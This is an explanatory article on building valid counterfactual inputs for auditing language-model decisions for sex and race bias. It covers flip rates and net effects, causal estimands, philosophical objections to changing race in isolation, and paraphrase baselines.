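# Constructing valid counterfactual inputs for auditing model decisions

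## What does a counterfactual audit measure?

A counterfactual audit tests whether a model's decision depends on a particular attribute of the input. The auditor takes a real input, changes only that attribute, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. Researchers have used the method on language models that screen job applications or rank emergency patients by urgency, and on systems that classify photographs, mostly to look for discrimination by sex or race.

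In a typical pair of inputs from *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, an exam question about a previously healthy 24-year-old man with six weeks of loose stools, abdominal pain and fever. They asked which biopsy finding would be most specific to his condition, and the model chose noncaseating granulomas, a mark of Crohn's disease. It chose the same finding when they changed the patient to a woman.

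Sex is the target attribute here, meaning the attribute whose influence the auditor wants to measure, and the question about the woman is the counterfactual input. If the two answers had differed, the auditor could have attributed the difference to the patient's sex only if the edit had changed nothing else. Any other change is an off-target change, which could also explain a difference in the answers. A single pair is weak evidence whether or not the answers differ, so auditors run hundreds or thousands of pairs.

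### Audit studies of employers and landlords

The design is much older than language models. Social scientists testing for discrimination used to send out pairs of trained applicants, matched as closely as possible except in race or sex, to apply for the same job, flat or credit card. Critics objected that two people never match completely, and that an employer might be reacting to something in a tester's appearance that the researchers had missed. In correspondence studies, researchers address this objection by sending fictitious applications instead of people and varying the applicant's name.

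In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent roughly 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts the second design, with fourteen language models in place of the employers. Each model received a real job posting and a candidate profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The two profiles in a pair had different names but the same education, work history, age and gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every later model tested showed either no clear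 gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

A name hints at social class as well as race, and scholars dispute whether race can vary alone at all. But auditing a model avoids one difficulty of auditing an employer, who would notice receiving the same CV under two names. A model that starts each request afresh has no memory of the first copy.

### Potential outcomes

In the standard statistical framework, which is largely due to Donald Rubin, each case *i* has two potential outcomes, *Y*ᵢ(1) with a treatment and *Y*ᵢ(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that case is the difference, *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0). Shukla (2025) explains in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* that a researcher can normally observe only one of the two outcomes, because a patient either took the drug or did not. Researchers therefore estimate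 the average treatment effect instead, E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)], which is the mean outcome if everyone had the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did. They can do this by giving the treatment to people at random.

In an audit, the treatment is a value of the target attribute and the outcome is the model's output. The auditor can run the model on each case twice, once with the person described as a man and once as a woman, and so see both potential outcomes. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a GPT model to simulate respondents to a household survey, counts this among the biggest advantages of experimenting on language models.

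This advantage is not quite complete, because a model can answer the same input differently on two runs. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, ran 499 unaltered patient records through Gemini-3-Flash twice with the randomness setting at zero, and two of them received different urgency ratings. The hiring audit *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) measured this variation by rescoring the original CVs in several independent runs.

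Seeing both outcomes also tells the auditor only about the model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) says of its own method that a changed decision shows influence within the model, not causation in the world. If a hiring model rejects a CV only after the name is changed to a woman's, the auditor has learned how the model treats that text, but not why women fare as they do in the labour market.

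### Flip rate and net effect

Suppose a model decides whether to refer patients to a specialist, and an auditor runs 100 cases through it twice, once with the patient described as a man and once as a woman. The model refers both versions in 50 cases, neither in 35, only the male version in 9, and only the female version in 6.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes in either direction, which here is (9 + 6)/100, or 15%. The figure is realistic, since *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same rate for patient gender on medical exam questions. The net effect, or average treatment effect, of being a man is much smaller. The model refers 59 of the men and 56 of the women, a difference of (9 − 6)/100, or 3 percentage points.

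Even those 3 points may be due to chance. If each of the 15 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would occur about 61% of the time. Gao and colleagues check for this with McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that agree. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the test computes (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), which exceeds 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty. Here it is 0.27. With a hundred times as many cases in the same proportions, it would be about 60, too large to attribute to chance.

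The two measures also differ in real audits. These are four of the models in Gao and colleagues' comparison of male and female candidates, which used 48,048 pairs for each model. The flip rates are calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Flip rate | Net gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,750 | 827 | 5.4% | +1.92 points |
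| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,873 | 1,886 | 7.8% | −0.03 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,137 | 3,926 | 10.5% | −5.80 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3,097 | 3,503 | 13.7% | −0.84 points |

Llama's decisions flip most often, but its net gap is about a seventh of Claude 3 Haiku's. Gemini's decision changes in 3,759 pairs, and the changes cancel almost exactly. Ranking the four models by flip rate would make GPT-3.5-turbo appear the fairest, although it has the second-largest net gap and is the only one that clearly favours men.

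Young and Matthews found a starker case in triage, where models rated patients on a five-level scale of urgency. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, giving the man the less urgent rating slightly more often than the woman. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in only 12.0% of pairs, but gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. The net tilt was roughly 4 percentage points against women for DeepSeek and 2 percentage points against men for Nemotron.

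The right measure depends on the complaint. The flip rate is relevant to a rejected applicant who asks "would I have got through under another name?", and the net effect is relevant to a regulator comparing two groups. Any instability in the decisions inflates the flip rate, including instability unrelated to sex. In the net effect, real influences that run in opposite directions can cancel out. For Gemini-3-Flash, Young and Matthews counted 0.91 flips against the woman for each flip against the man among patients aged 18 to 44, and 2.13 among those aged 65 and over. An average over all ages obscures this difference.

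Counting changed decisions also misses shifts in a model's probabilities that are too small to change its decision. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85, which leaves the answer at "yes". An auditor who can read the probabilities can capture such shifts by averaging the differences in probability instead.

### Infer, set, recompute

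Potential outcomes define an effect, but they don't specify how to construct the counterfactual input. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a procedure that starts from a structural causal model. This model consists of hidden background variables, observed variables, and an equation for each observed variable that gives its value from its causes. Shukla describes the procedure's three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

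In a toy model of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, a person's level is 15 grams per decilitre for a man or 13.5 for a woman, plus a personal term that stands for diet, illness and all other unrecorded factors. The record is of a man whose level is 12.5.

1. Infer the hidden background from the observed case. This man is 2.5 below the male level, so his personal term is −2.5.
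2. Set the attribute. Sex becomes female, and the personal term stays as it was.
3. Recompute what follows from the attribute. The level is now 13.5 − 2.5, or 11.0.

The original record describes a man with a haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL, and the counterfactual record describes a woman with a recomputed level of 11.0. An auditor who only swaps the words for sex leaves the level at 12.5, which describes a different woman. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 13 in men and below 12 in women, so the man and the woman at 11.0 both have it, but the woman at 12.5 does not. A model that changed its diagnosis after the word swap would therefore be correct.

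Most audits swap the words anyway. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage advice, the editing instructions are to change every pronoun and gendered noun and leave all other medical content exactly as written. Young and Matthews likewise hold symptoms, vital signs and medications fixed, and they exclude 22 records, such as those involving pregnancy or prostate complaints, where a swap would make no clinical sense. These audits measure how a patient's stated sex affects the model's output given the same chart, which is defensible but differs from the quantity that the three steps produce.

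An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including what it holds fixed. "The effect of gender" is too loose to specify one, because the result can depend on whether the person's name changes too. The main edit in Young and Matthews' audit changed both the patient's gender and first name, and with DeepSeek-V3.1 it produced 2.15 flips against the woman for each one against the man. When they changed the gender but kept the name, the ratio fell to 1.57. With Gemini-3-Flash it fell from 1.34 to 1.00, meaning flips were equally common in both directions, though they ran the second Gemini test through a different hosting service, which may explain some of the drop.

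### Two meanings of "valid"

Researchers in a neighbouring field, who build explanations of model decisions, also produce counterfactuals, but they use them to show what would have to change for the model to decide otherwise. A refused borrower might learn that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. For this purpose, an altered input that leaves the decision unchanged counts as a failure because it explains nothing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes a changed prediction in its definition of a counterfactual.

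Researchers who study explanations therefore score their tools by how often they flip the decision. *iFlip* (2026), a method for rewriting texts, reports a "label flipping rate" as its measure of validity, and *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) reports a "flip rate" for altered images. An auditor calculates the rate the same way, but treats a high figure as a finding about the model rather than as a success for the tool.

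In an audit, a counterfactual input is valid if it differs from the original only in the target attribute, whether or not the output changes. The Crohn's disease pair shows how much the two meanings differ. Purkayastha and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct, and the model proposed changing the patient's sex. An automated judge gave the change full marks for plausibility, but the answer stayed the same, so Purkayastha and colleagues recorded the counterfactual as invalid. An auditor looking for sex bias would keep the pair and count it as a case where sex made no difference.

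Confusing the two can ruin an audit. If an auditor uses an explanation tool and keeps only the pairs it labels valid, they discard every case in which the attribute did not matter, so the flip rate among the remaining pairs is 100% for any model.

### Making the second version

Auditors make the comparison in three ways. People can edit the input, by hand or with fixed rules for replacing words. A generative model can write or draw the altered version. Or the auditor can leave the input unchanged and use activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) to strengthen or weaken a concept such as "female".

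Any of these can produce an input or internal state that is off-distribution, meaning unlike those that occur in the model's ordinary use. Explanation researchers treat a related property, plausibility, as separate from validity. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines a counterfactual as plausible if its values lie within the data distribution and are not outliers.

Purkayastha and colleagues ran into the problem when they tested for demographic bias by putting a fixed sentence before each exam question, giving a race, a sex and, in many cases, a default age of 45. One question, about a young woman with double vision, then began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed its answer under four of the six versions of that sentence. But the edit added a new age and a second patient along with the race and sex, and clinics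 don't write notes that way. The researchers call the exercise a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention.

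## Can one attribute change while the rest stays fixed?

More careful editing would have kept the second patient out of Purkayastha and colleagues' exam question. But some legal scholars and philosophers argue that even the most careful edit cannot change a person's race and leave everything else about them the same. If they are right, an auditor who reports "the effect of race" on a model's decisions has not yet said what they measured.

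They criticize a familiar legal test. In one American employment case, the court said the central question was whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if the worker were identical in every other respect. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) points out that Pearl cites this ruling to support his causal theory of discrimination. The Supreme Court gave a similar instruction in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), about a man whose employer fired him for being gay: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

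The justices then disagreed about what to hold fixed when changing the employee's sex. The majority held fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to, and so compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job. The dissenters held fixed his being gay, and so compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would have lost hers. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that the choice is partly a moral one. An auditor whose test input is a job application from a man who mentions his husband has to make the same choice, because the counterfactual applicant could be a woman with a husband or a woman with a wife.

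### Causes and constituents

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) states the objection most fully. Kohler-Hausmann holds a constructivist theory of race. On this theory, racial categories were created over centuries by slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, not by biology, and institutions such as schools and housing markets still maintain them. Skin colour, or a name like Jamal, signifies race only because of that history.

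Names, schools and neighbourhoods therefore partly constitute race rather than result from it. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains the difference with everyday cases. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently of each other. August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because August is a summer month by definition. Belief in the Resurrection is likewise part of being a Catholic, not a result of it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service, the word "Catholic" would come to mean something else.

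This matters because causal models like Pearl's require modularity: a researcher must be able to change one variable, or one causal link, while all the other links go on working as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Two equations describe the process:

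- *D* = *f*(*S*): the choice of department depends on sex.
- *A* = *g*(*S*, *D*): admission depends on sex and on the department.

To isolate the direct effect of sex, the researcher sets *D* to a single department for everyone and compares the values of *g* for men and women. This works only if *g* stays the same when the researcher overrides *f*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that it would, because they consider the association of mathematics with men part of what sex means in society. If as many women as men applied to study mathematics, an admissions committee might respond differently to a woman's application, and *g* would then change as well.

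Mossé and colleagues apply the argument to the résumé of a hypothetical applicant called Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. The auditor wants to make him white while holding his name and degree fixed, but these are much of what identifies him as Black. White men called Jamal who studied at Howard may exist, but a reader would find such a person unusual and would no longer infer the same things from "Jamal" and "Howard". Mossé and colleagues compare this to trying to turn a red object blue while keeping it crimson, which is impossible.

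Even a credential with no racial association can change in meaning when the applicant's race changes. Kohler-Hausmann considers an auditor who lists a high school diploma for both a Black and a white applicant. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may take the same diploma as weaker evidence of ability when the applicant is Black. The auditor could name a mostly white school or an integrated one, or add a test score, but the meaning of each of these also depends on the applicant's race.

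Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can reveal discrimination, but she argues that they do so because most people agree that two applicants with matching credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the researcher has isolated race. Where people disagree about what applicants deserve, the experiment cannot settle whether the employer discriminated. For example, if a man and a woman attend interviews in identical skirts and the man gets fewer offers, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what an employer may fairly expect people to wear.

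The raw result of a model audit holds even if this argument is correct. If a model advances Greg and rejects Jamal on otherwise identical text, the change of name made the difference, whatever race is. The argument challenges the inference from "the effect of this name" to "the effect of race", and the main replies to it justify that inference in different ways.

### Perceptions, bundles and signals

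James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers should manipulate the decision-maker's perception of an applicant's race rather than the race itself. Researchers then do not need to imagine how the applicant's life would have differed if they had been born another race. The treatment occurs when the decision-maker learns the applicant's race. The applicant's schooling and work history come before that moment, so researchers can hold them fixed. In a model audit, the decision-maker is the model and the treatment is the text that indicates race.

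Researchers can also use the timing to decide what not to hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a federal judge who faulted an analysis of traffic stops for leaving out, among other things, the driver's attitude towards the police. But an officer judges attitude after seeing the driver, so the driver's ethnicity may already have influenced that judgement. Controlling for attitude could therefore remove part of the effect under study.

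Kohler-Hausmann argues that Greiner and Rubin have moved the difficulty without removing it. Their proposal requires decision-makers who can see two applicants as identical except for race. She says an employer does not read a neutral list of qualifications and then add race to it, just as people do not think of Germany as neutral territory with Germanness added. The proposal also assumes that how a decision-maker comes to perceive race does not affect the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for a language model, because a name, a photograph and the words "Black applicant" are very different inputs.

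Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks". The bundle includes names, dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour, and although nobody can manipulate the whole, an experimenter can change one stick at a time. This has the practical merit of making auditors say which stick they changed. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor implies each stick keeps its properties when the others change. An invented example shows what goes wrong if it does not. Suppose a hiring model advances these percentages of otherwise identical résumés:

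| | State university | Howard University |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 50% | 47% |
| Jamal | 46% | 46% |

For Greg at the state university, changing only the name lowers the score by 4 points, and changing only the university lowers it by 3. Changing both lowers it by 4 points, not 7, so an auditor who tested each attribute separately and added the results would overstate the combined effect. Testing all four combinations of name and university reveals the discrepancy, and takes almost no extra effort with a model.

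Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects to the bundle for a different reason. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that signaled an applicant's race to employers, so a name is a proxy for race rather than a part of it. Weinberger therefore describes the experiment with three variables: a category *C* (race), a signal *S* (the name) and an outcome *Y* (the callback). The experimenter leaves *C* unchanged and sets *S* to the value it would have had if *C* had been different.

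Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity affects price only because of social conventions, but it is still more than the label on the painting. Weinberger thinks the same can be true of race, and that a constructivist can therefore accept the experiment.

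The method depends on the signal being reliable. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find names more common among Black Americans, then surveyed people about which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which respondents did not perceive as Black. A model audit depends on which race the model associates with each name, so a survey of people is only indirect evidence. An auditor can check this more directly by having the model predict each applicant's race from the résumé.

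An experimenter can also hide a signal of the attribute. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police stops by day with stops by night, when officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race before stopping the car. A model auditor can similarly delete the names from real résumés and see whether the gap between the model's decisions for Black and white applicants shrinks.

Weinberger concedes that signals cannot always be isolated. A group of academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 as a play with the candidates' sexes reversed. The actors copied the words and gestures, and many in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the real one. Some wondered why he smiled so much. Audiences interpret a smile differently on a man and on a woman, so the result does not rule out sexism in reactions to the real debate. The academics could have made the male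 Clinton smile less, but they would then have had to consider tone of voice, posture and every other gesture. Weinberger says that when the list of signals has no end, the question of what effect sex had is no longer clearly defined.

A résumé screened by a language model is close to the favourable end of this range. The model receives only the text, which contains a limited number of signals that the auditor can search for. A transcript of an hour-long interview is closer to the debate. Mossé and colleagues think Weinberger is too optimistic even about résumés, because research on race perception suggests that a single racial cue changes how people interpret the rest of what they see. The auditor has to test whether such a cue has the same effect on a given model.

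### What does a perception of race contain?

Greiner and Rubin's proposal leaves open what decision-makers perceive when they perceive race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines this question by imagining a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. In one version she has warts and a pointy hat, and the anthropologist records whether the observers scream.

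On a thin account of perception, all the observers see the same stick-waving, and some also notice that the woman is a witch. On a thick account, one group sees a witch casting a spell and the other sees a woman talking to herself and waving a branch, so the action the anthropologist meant to hold fixed is no longer the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold the thick view of race and rewrite the average treatment effect to reflect it. In the usual notation, the effect of race on a prosecutor's decision to bring charges is E[*Y*(*b*, *x*) − *Y*(*w*, *x*)], where *b* and *w* are the perceived races and *x* is the rest of the file. They replace *x* with *bx* or *wx*, the file as the prosecutor understands it when it belongs to a Black or a white person. If neither defendant has previous arrests, a prosecutor who knows that Black Americans face a higher risk of arrest may find the Black defendant's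 clean record more surprising. If police arrested both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white defendant seems out of place even though the files list the same location.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees with similar records at similar rates and took this as evidence that race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this shows an absence of discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat the same record the same way, whoever has it. That is a moral premise, and they want researchers to defend it openly.

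The same issue arises with names. Studies have found that distinctively Black names also lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class and criminal record. A researcher could treat those beliefs as confounders and try to remove them, or treat them as part of what it means to perceive someone as Black.

An auditor can at least test whether these beliefs affect a language model's decisions. The auditor can ask the model to estimate each applicant's family income from the two résumés, or state the same family background in both and see whether the gap in decisions shrinks. If it does, the model was probably using the name as evidence of class, although, as in the Brownsville case, the added sentence may mean different things on the two résumés. Neither test settles whether the class-related part of the gap should count as part of "the effect of race", though it is hard to see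 why it shouldn't from the point of view of an applicant rejected because his name suggested poverty.

### Direct and total effects

Changing an attribute is also ambiguous when it influences other features. In the haemoglobin example, changing the patient's sex could mean leaving the blood test result alone or recomputing it. Leaving all other features alone gives a direct effect of the attribute, while recomputing every feature that depends on it gives the total effect.

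Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a definition of fairness on the total effect. A decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. For a predictor *Ŷ*, an attribute *A* with actual value *a*, and other observed features *X* = *x*, the definition requires that

P(*Ŷ* with *A* set to *a* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* with *A* set to *a*′ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

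for every outcome *y* and every other possible value *a*′. The conditions after the bar describe the real person on both sides, and the right-hand side is what Pearl's three steps produce from that person's record.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) discusses at length the example of a system that admits students to law school by predicting their first-year grades. Its inputs are each applicant's sex, race, college grades and entrance-exam score. Changing only the stated race shows whether the system uses race directly. Testing for counterfactual fairness also requires estimating what college grades and exam score the same applicant would have had as a member of another race.

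A loan application shows how far apart the two effects can be. In this toy example, annual income in thousands of dollars is 50 for a man or 42 for a woman, plus a personal term. The lender's model gives a score equal to income, plus 4 points if the applicant is a woman. The applicant is a woman who earns 43, so her personal term is 1 and her score is 47.

| Version | Income | Score | Decision if the pass mark is 50 | Decision if the pass mark is 45 |
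|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman who applied | 43 | 47 | Refuse | Approve |
| A man with the same income | 43 | 43 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A man with recomputed income | 51 | 51 | Approve | Approve |

For this applicant, the direct effect of being a man is 43 − 47, or −4 points, and the total effect is 51 − 47, or +4. With a pass mark of 50, an auditor who swaps only the sex finds no change in the decision, although by Kusner and colleagues' definition she lost the loan because of her sex. With a pass mark of 45, the swap changes the decision and the recomputed version does not. The lender's model is plausible, since several models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women over men with identical qualifications. That comparison does not measure how women fare when the qualifications themselves reflect unequal opportunities.

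An auditor can measure the natural direct effect by leaving each applicant's own income in place, or the controlled direct effect at a chosen income by assigning that income to every applicant. The two effects are equal in the toy model because the 4-point bonus is the same for everyone. If only low earners received it, the controlled direct effect would depend on the income the auditor chose.

Most audits of language models measure direct effects, partly for practical reasons. Measuring a total effect requires equations for how race or sex influences income, schooling and everything else in the file, and résumés don't provide those equations. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that without the connections between features, counterfactual fairness becomes indistinguishable from individual fairness, the older idea that a system should treat similar people alike.

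A total effect is not always the right standard either. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) describes a person with a severe visual impairment, which is a protected disability. The impairment reduces the person's ability to drive, and it seems fair to consider driving ability when predicting accidents. The disability then has a large total effect on the prediction, but the effect is not obviously unjust.

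As a compromise, researchers have tried separating the paths along which an attribute acts. The second part of Phenomenal World's series (2019) describes methods that keep only the effects along paths deemed fair. In the loan example, a researcher might let income count but block any influence of sex through the choice of a part-time job. But this requires someone to decide which paths are fair and to know which variables they pass through. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) questions the assumption that a researcher knows the causal graph, and also relays the constructivist objection. An analysis that separates more paths must assume modularity in more places.

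### One attribute, many versions

Mossé and colleagues propose a resolution to the dispute that leads to a condition an auditor can check. They treat race as a summary of lower-level attributes, just as "red" summarizes crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, it will stop pecking at an object whether an experimenter changes it from crimson to cyan or from scarlet to turquoise, so "red" is good enough for stating the cause. Similarly, changing a person's race means changing some of the attributes that constitute it, so race doesn't need to vary independently of them.

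"The effect of race" is well defined only if every lower-level change that switches an input from one race to another has about the same effect. Replacing Greg with Jamal is one such change, and replacing Harvard with Howard is another. If a model responds differently to the two, the phrase is ambiguous until someone specifies which change they mean or how to average them.

Epidemiologists know this problem well. In *Does Water Kill?* (2016), Miguel Hernán argued that the question in the title is too vague to answer. Water can drown people or save them from dehydration, so the answer depends on how much water, in what form, and compared with what. In earlier work with Sarah Taubman, he made the same point about obesity. People can lose weight through exercise, diet or surgery, and these methods may affect lifespan differently even if they lead to the same weight.

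Tyler VanderWeele stated the condition formally in 2009. Let *Y*ᵢ(*a*, *k*) be the outcome for case *i* when the attribute takes the value *a* by way of version *k*. The effect of the attribute is well defined without mentioning versions if

*Y*ᵢ(*a*, *k*) = *Y*ᵢ(*a*, *k*′) for all versions *k* and *k*′.

VanderWeele called this treatment-variation irrelevance. If it fails, a study can still estimate an average over versions, but the result depends on how often each version occurs in the study.

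One way to tell a hiring model that an applicant is a woman is to change the first name from Michael to Emily. This is the most natural edit, because most résumés carry a name and few state a sex. But names also suggest age, ethnicity and class, and Emily was most popular in a different generation from Michael. Using many pairs of names matched on those associations reduces the problem. Young and Matthews' triage results suggest that names matter, since the tilt against women was smaller when they kept the name and changed only the gender.

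Pronouns carry less extra information in a reference letter than in a résumé, because a letter uses "she" and "her" anyway. People seldom write résumés in the third person, so the auditor would have to add a line such as "she/her" under the name. That line also shows that the applicant chose to state her pronouns, and a reader might infer something about her age or politics from that choice.

A stated sex ("Sex: female") is the least ambiguous signal, but it is conspicuous in countries where applicants normally leave it out, and it may prompt a model to draw on anti-discrimination rules when a name would not. The male version needs a matching line, or the comparison will include the effect of mentioning sex at all. In a footnote about race, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the similar point that a ticked box, a description and the sight of a person may each bring different things to mind.

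The fourth option is a degree from a women's college, which changes the applicant's education along with her sex. This is a compound treatment, an intervention that changes several things at once, so its effect cannot be attributed to any one of them. The auditor must also choose a college for the man. America has only a handful of men's colleges, and a mixed college may differ in prestige, size and location. Still, this edit can catch bias that the others, such as a name swap, miss. For example, Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's".

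Suppose a model advances 50% of the male résumés. For the female versions, it advances 47% with a changed name, 49% with added pronouns, 52% with a stated sex and 44% with a women's college. The gap between women and men then ranges from +2 to −6 percentage points. An equal average over the four versions gives −2, which matches none of them. Weighting the versions by how often each signal appears in real applications would give a figure close to −3, because names are the most common signal. An employer using the model would probably want to know this weighted figure, but it would hide the 6-point penalty for a women's college, which affects few applicants.

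If all four versions give similar results, an auditor can reasonably call those results the effect of sex. If the results differ, the auditor should report each one with the edit that produced it. The versions also differ in wording and length, and those differences need a separate statistical correction. Photographs raise the same difficulty, because darkening a person's skin is only one way to change their race in the image.

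### What "the effect of race" can mean

For a hiring model, the phrase can stand for at least nine estimands. Each requires a different edit.

| What the auditor wants to know | What stays fixed | The edit that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one particular name | All other text | Replace Greg with Jamal |
| Effect of race as names signal it | All other text, and the average age and class associations of the names | Swap many matched names that the model associates with one race or the other, and average |
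| Effect of stated race | All other text, including the name | Put "Race: Black" in one version and "Race: white" in the other |
| Effect of race apart from beliefs about class | All other text, and the stated family background | Add the same family background to both versions, then swap the names |
| Natural direct effect | Each applicant's own qualifications | Change the signals of race and leave each record as it is |
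| Controlled direct effect | One set of qualifications chosen by the auditor | Give every applicant those qualifications, then change the signals of race |
| Total effect, as in counterfactual fairness | Only what race does not influence | Change race and recompute schooling, income and address from a causal model |
| Effect along paths judged unfair | Features on the paths judged fair | Change race and recompute only the features on the unfair paths, such as address |
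| Effect of the whole bundle | Only what does not go with race | Change name, school and neighbourhood together, to a combination typical of the other group |

Mossé and colleagues separate all of these questions from a further one, which asks what would have happened if the racial categories themselves had meant something different. No edit to an applicant's résumé can answer it, because a model learns what "Jamal" and "Howard" mean from the text of an existing society, and the edit does not change that text.

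## Did the attribute change the answer, or did the editing?

After choosing an estimand, an auditor still has to put it into words, and language models often change their answers when only the wording changes. Yang and colleagues measured this with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They left out questions where gender was clinically relevant. When they swapped the gendered terms in the rest, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and had another language model reword one sentence of each question, the answer changed on 14.1%.

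A gap of 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so these flips are no evidence that the model is sensitive to gender in particular. A larger model changed fewer of its answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, and this gap was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Gender probably affects the larger model's answers, but rewording alone produced about four-fifths as many flips.

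Even a one-word gender swap is a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the gender. Yang and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare the effect of every edit with a paraphrase baseline, the output change caused by rewording that keeps the meaning and alters about as many words.

### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

The procedure has five steps.

1. Make the audited edit and calculate what share of the tokens it changed. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.
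2. Have a language model (GPT-5.2, in this case) reword the original text, keeping the meaning and changing the same share of tokens. A program measures each attempt and sends it back, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point. If no attempt gets there, keep the closest one below the target.
3. Run the audited model on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase.
4. For each case, measure how far the edit moved the output and how far the paraphrase moved it, and subtract the second from the first.
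5. Test whether the average difference is greater than zero.

One test case is a Reddit post from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, the "F" in "28F". The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

Matching the size of the two edits matters because models react more to longer edits. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, whether patients could look after themselves at home. It changed 6% of its answers when they reworded 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they reworded 60%. An auditor could therefore miss a real effect by comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase, or find an effect that isn't there by comparing a heavy gender rewrite with a one-word paraphrase.

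Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, which puts the same irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment," in front of every case. However, that sentence does not match the length of the edit. Another option is to have a model rewrite both halves of each pair, so that both show signs of editing.

### Measuring how far an answer moved

To capture shifts that leave the answer unchanged, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, Yang and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two probability distributions, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

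JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(*P*‖*M*), is the sum of *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)] over the possible answers *k*. The JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

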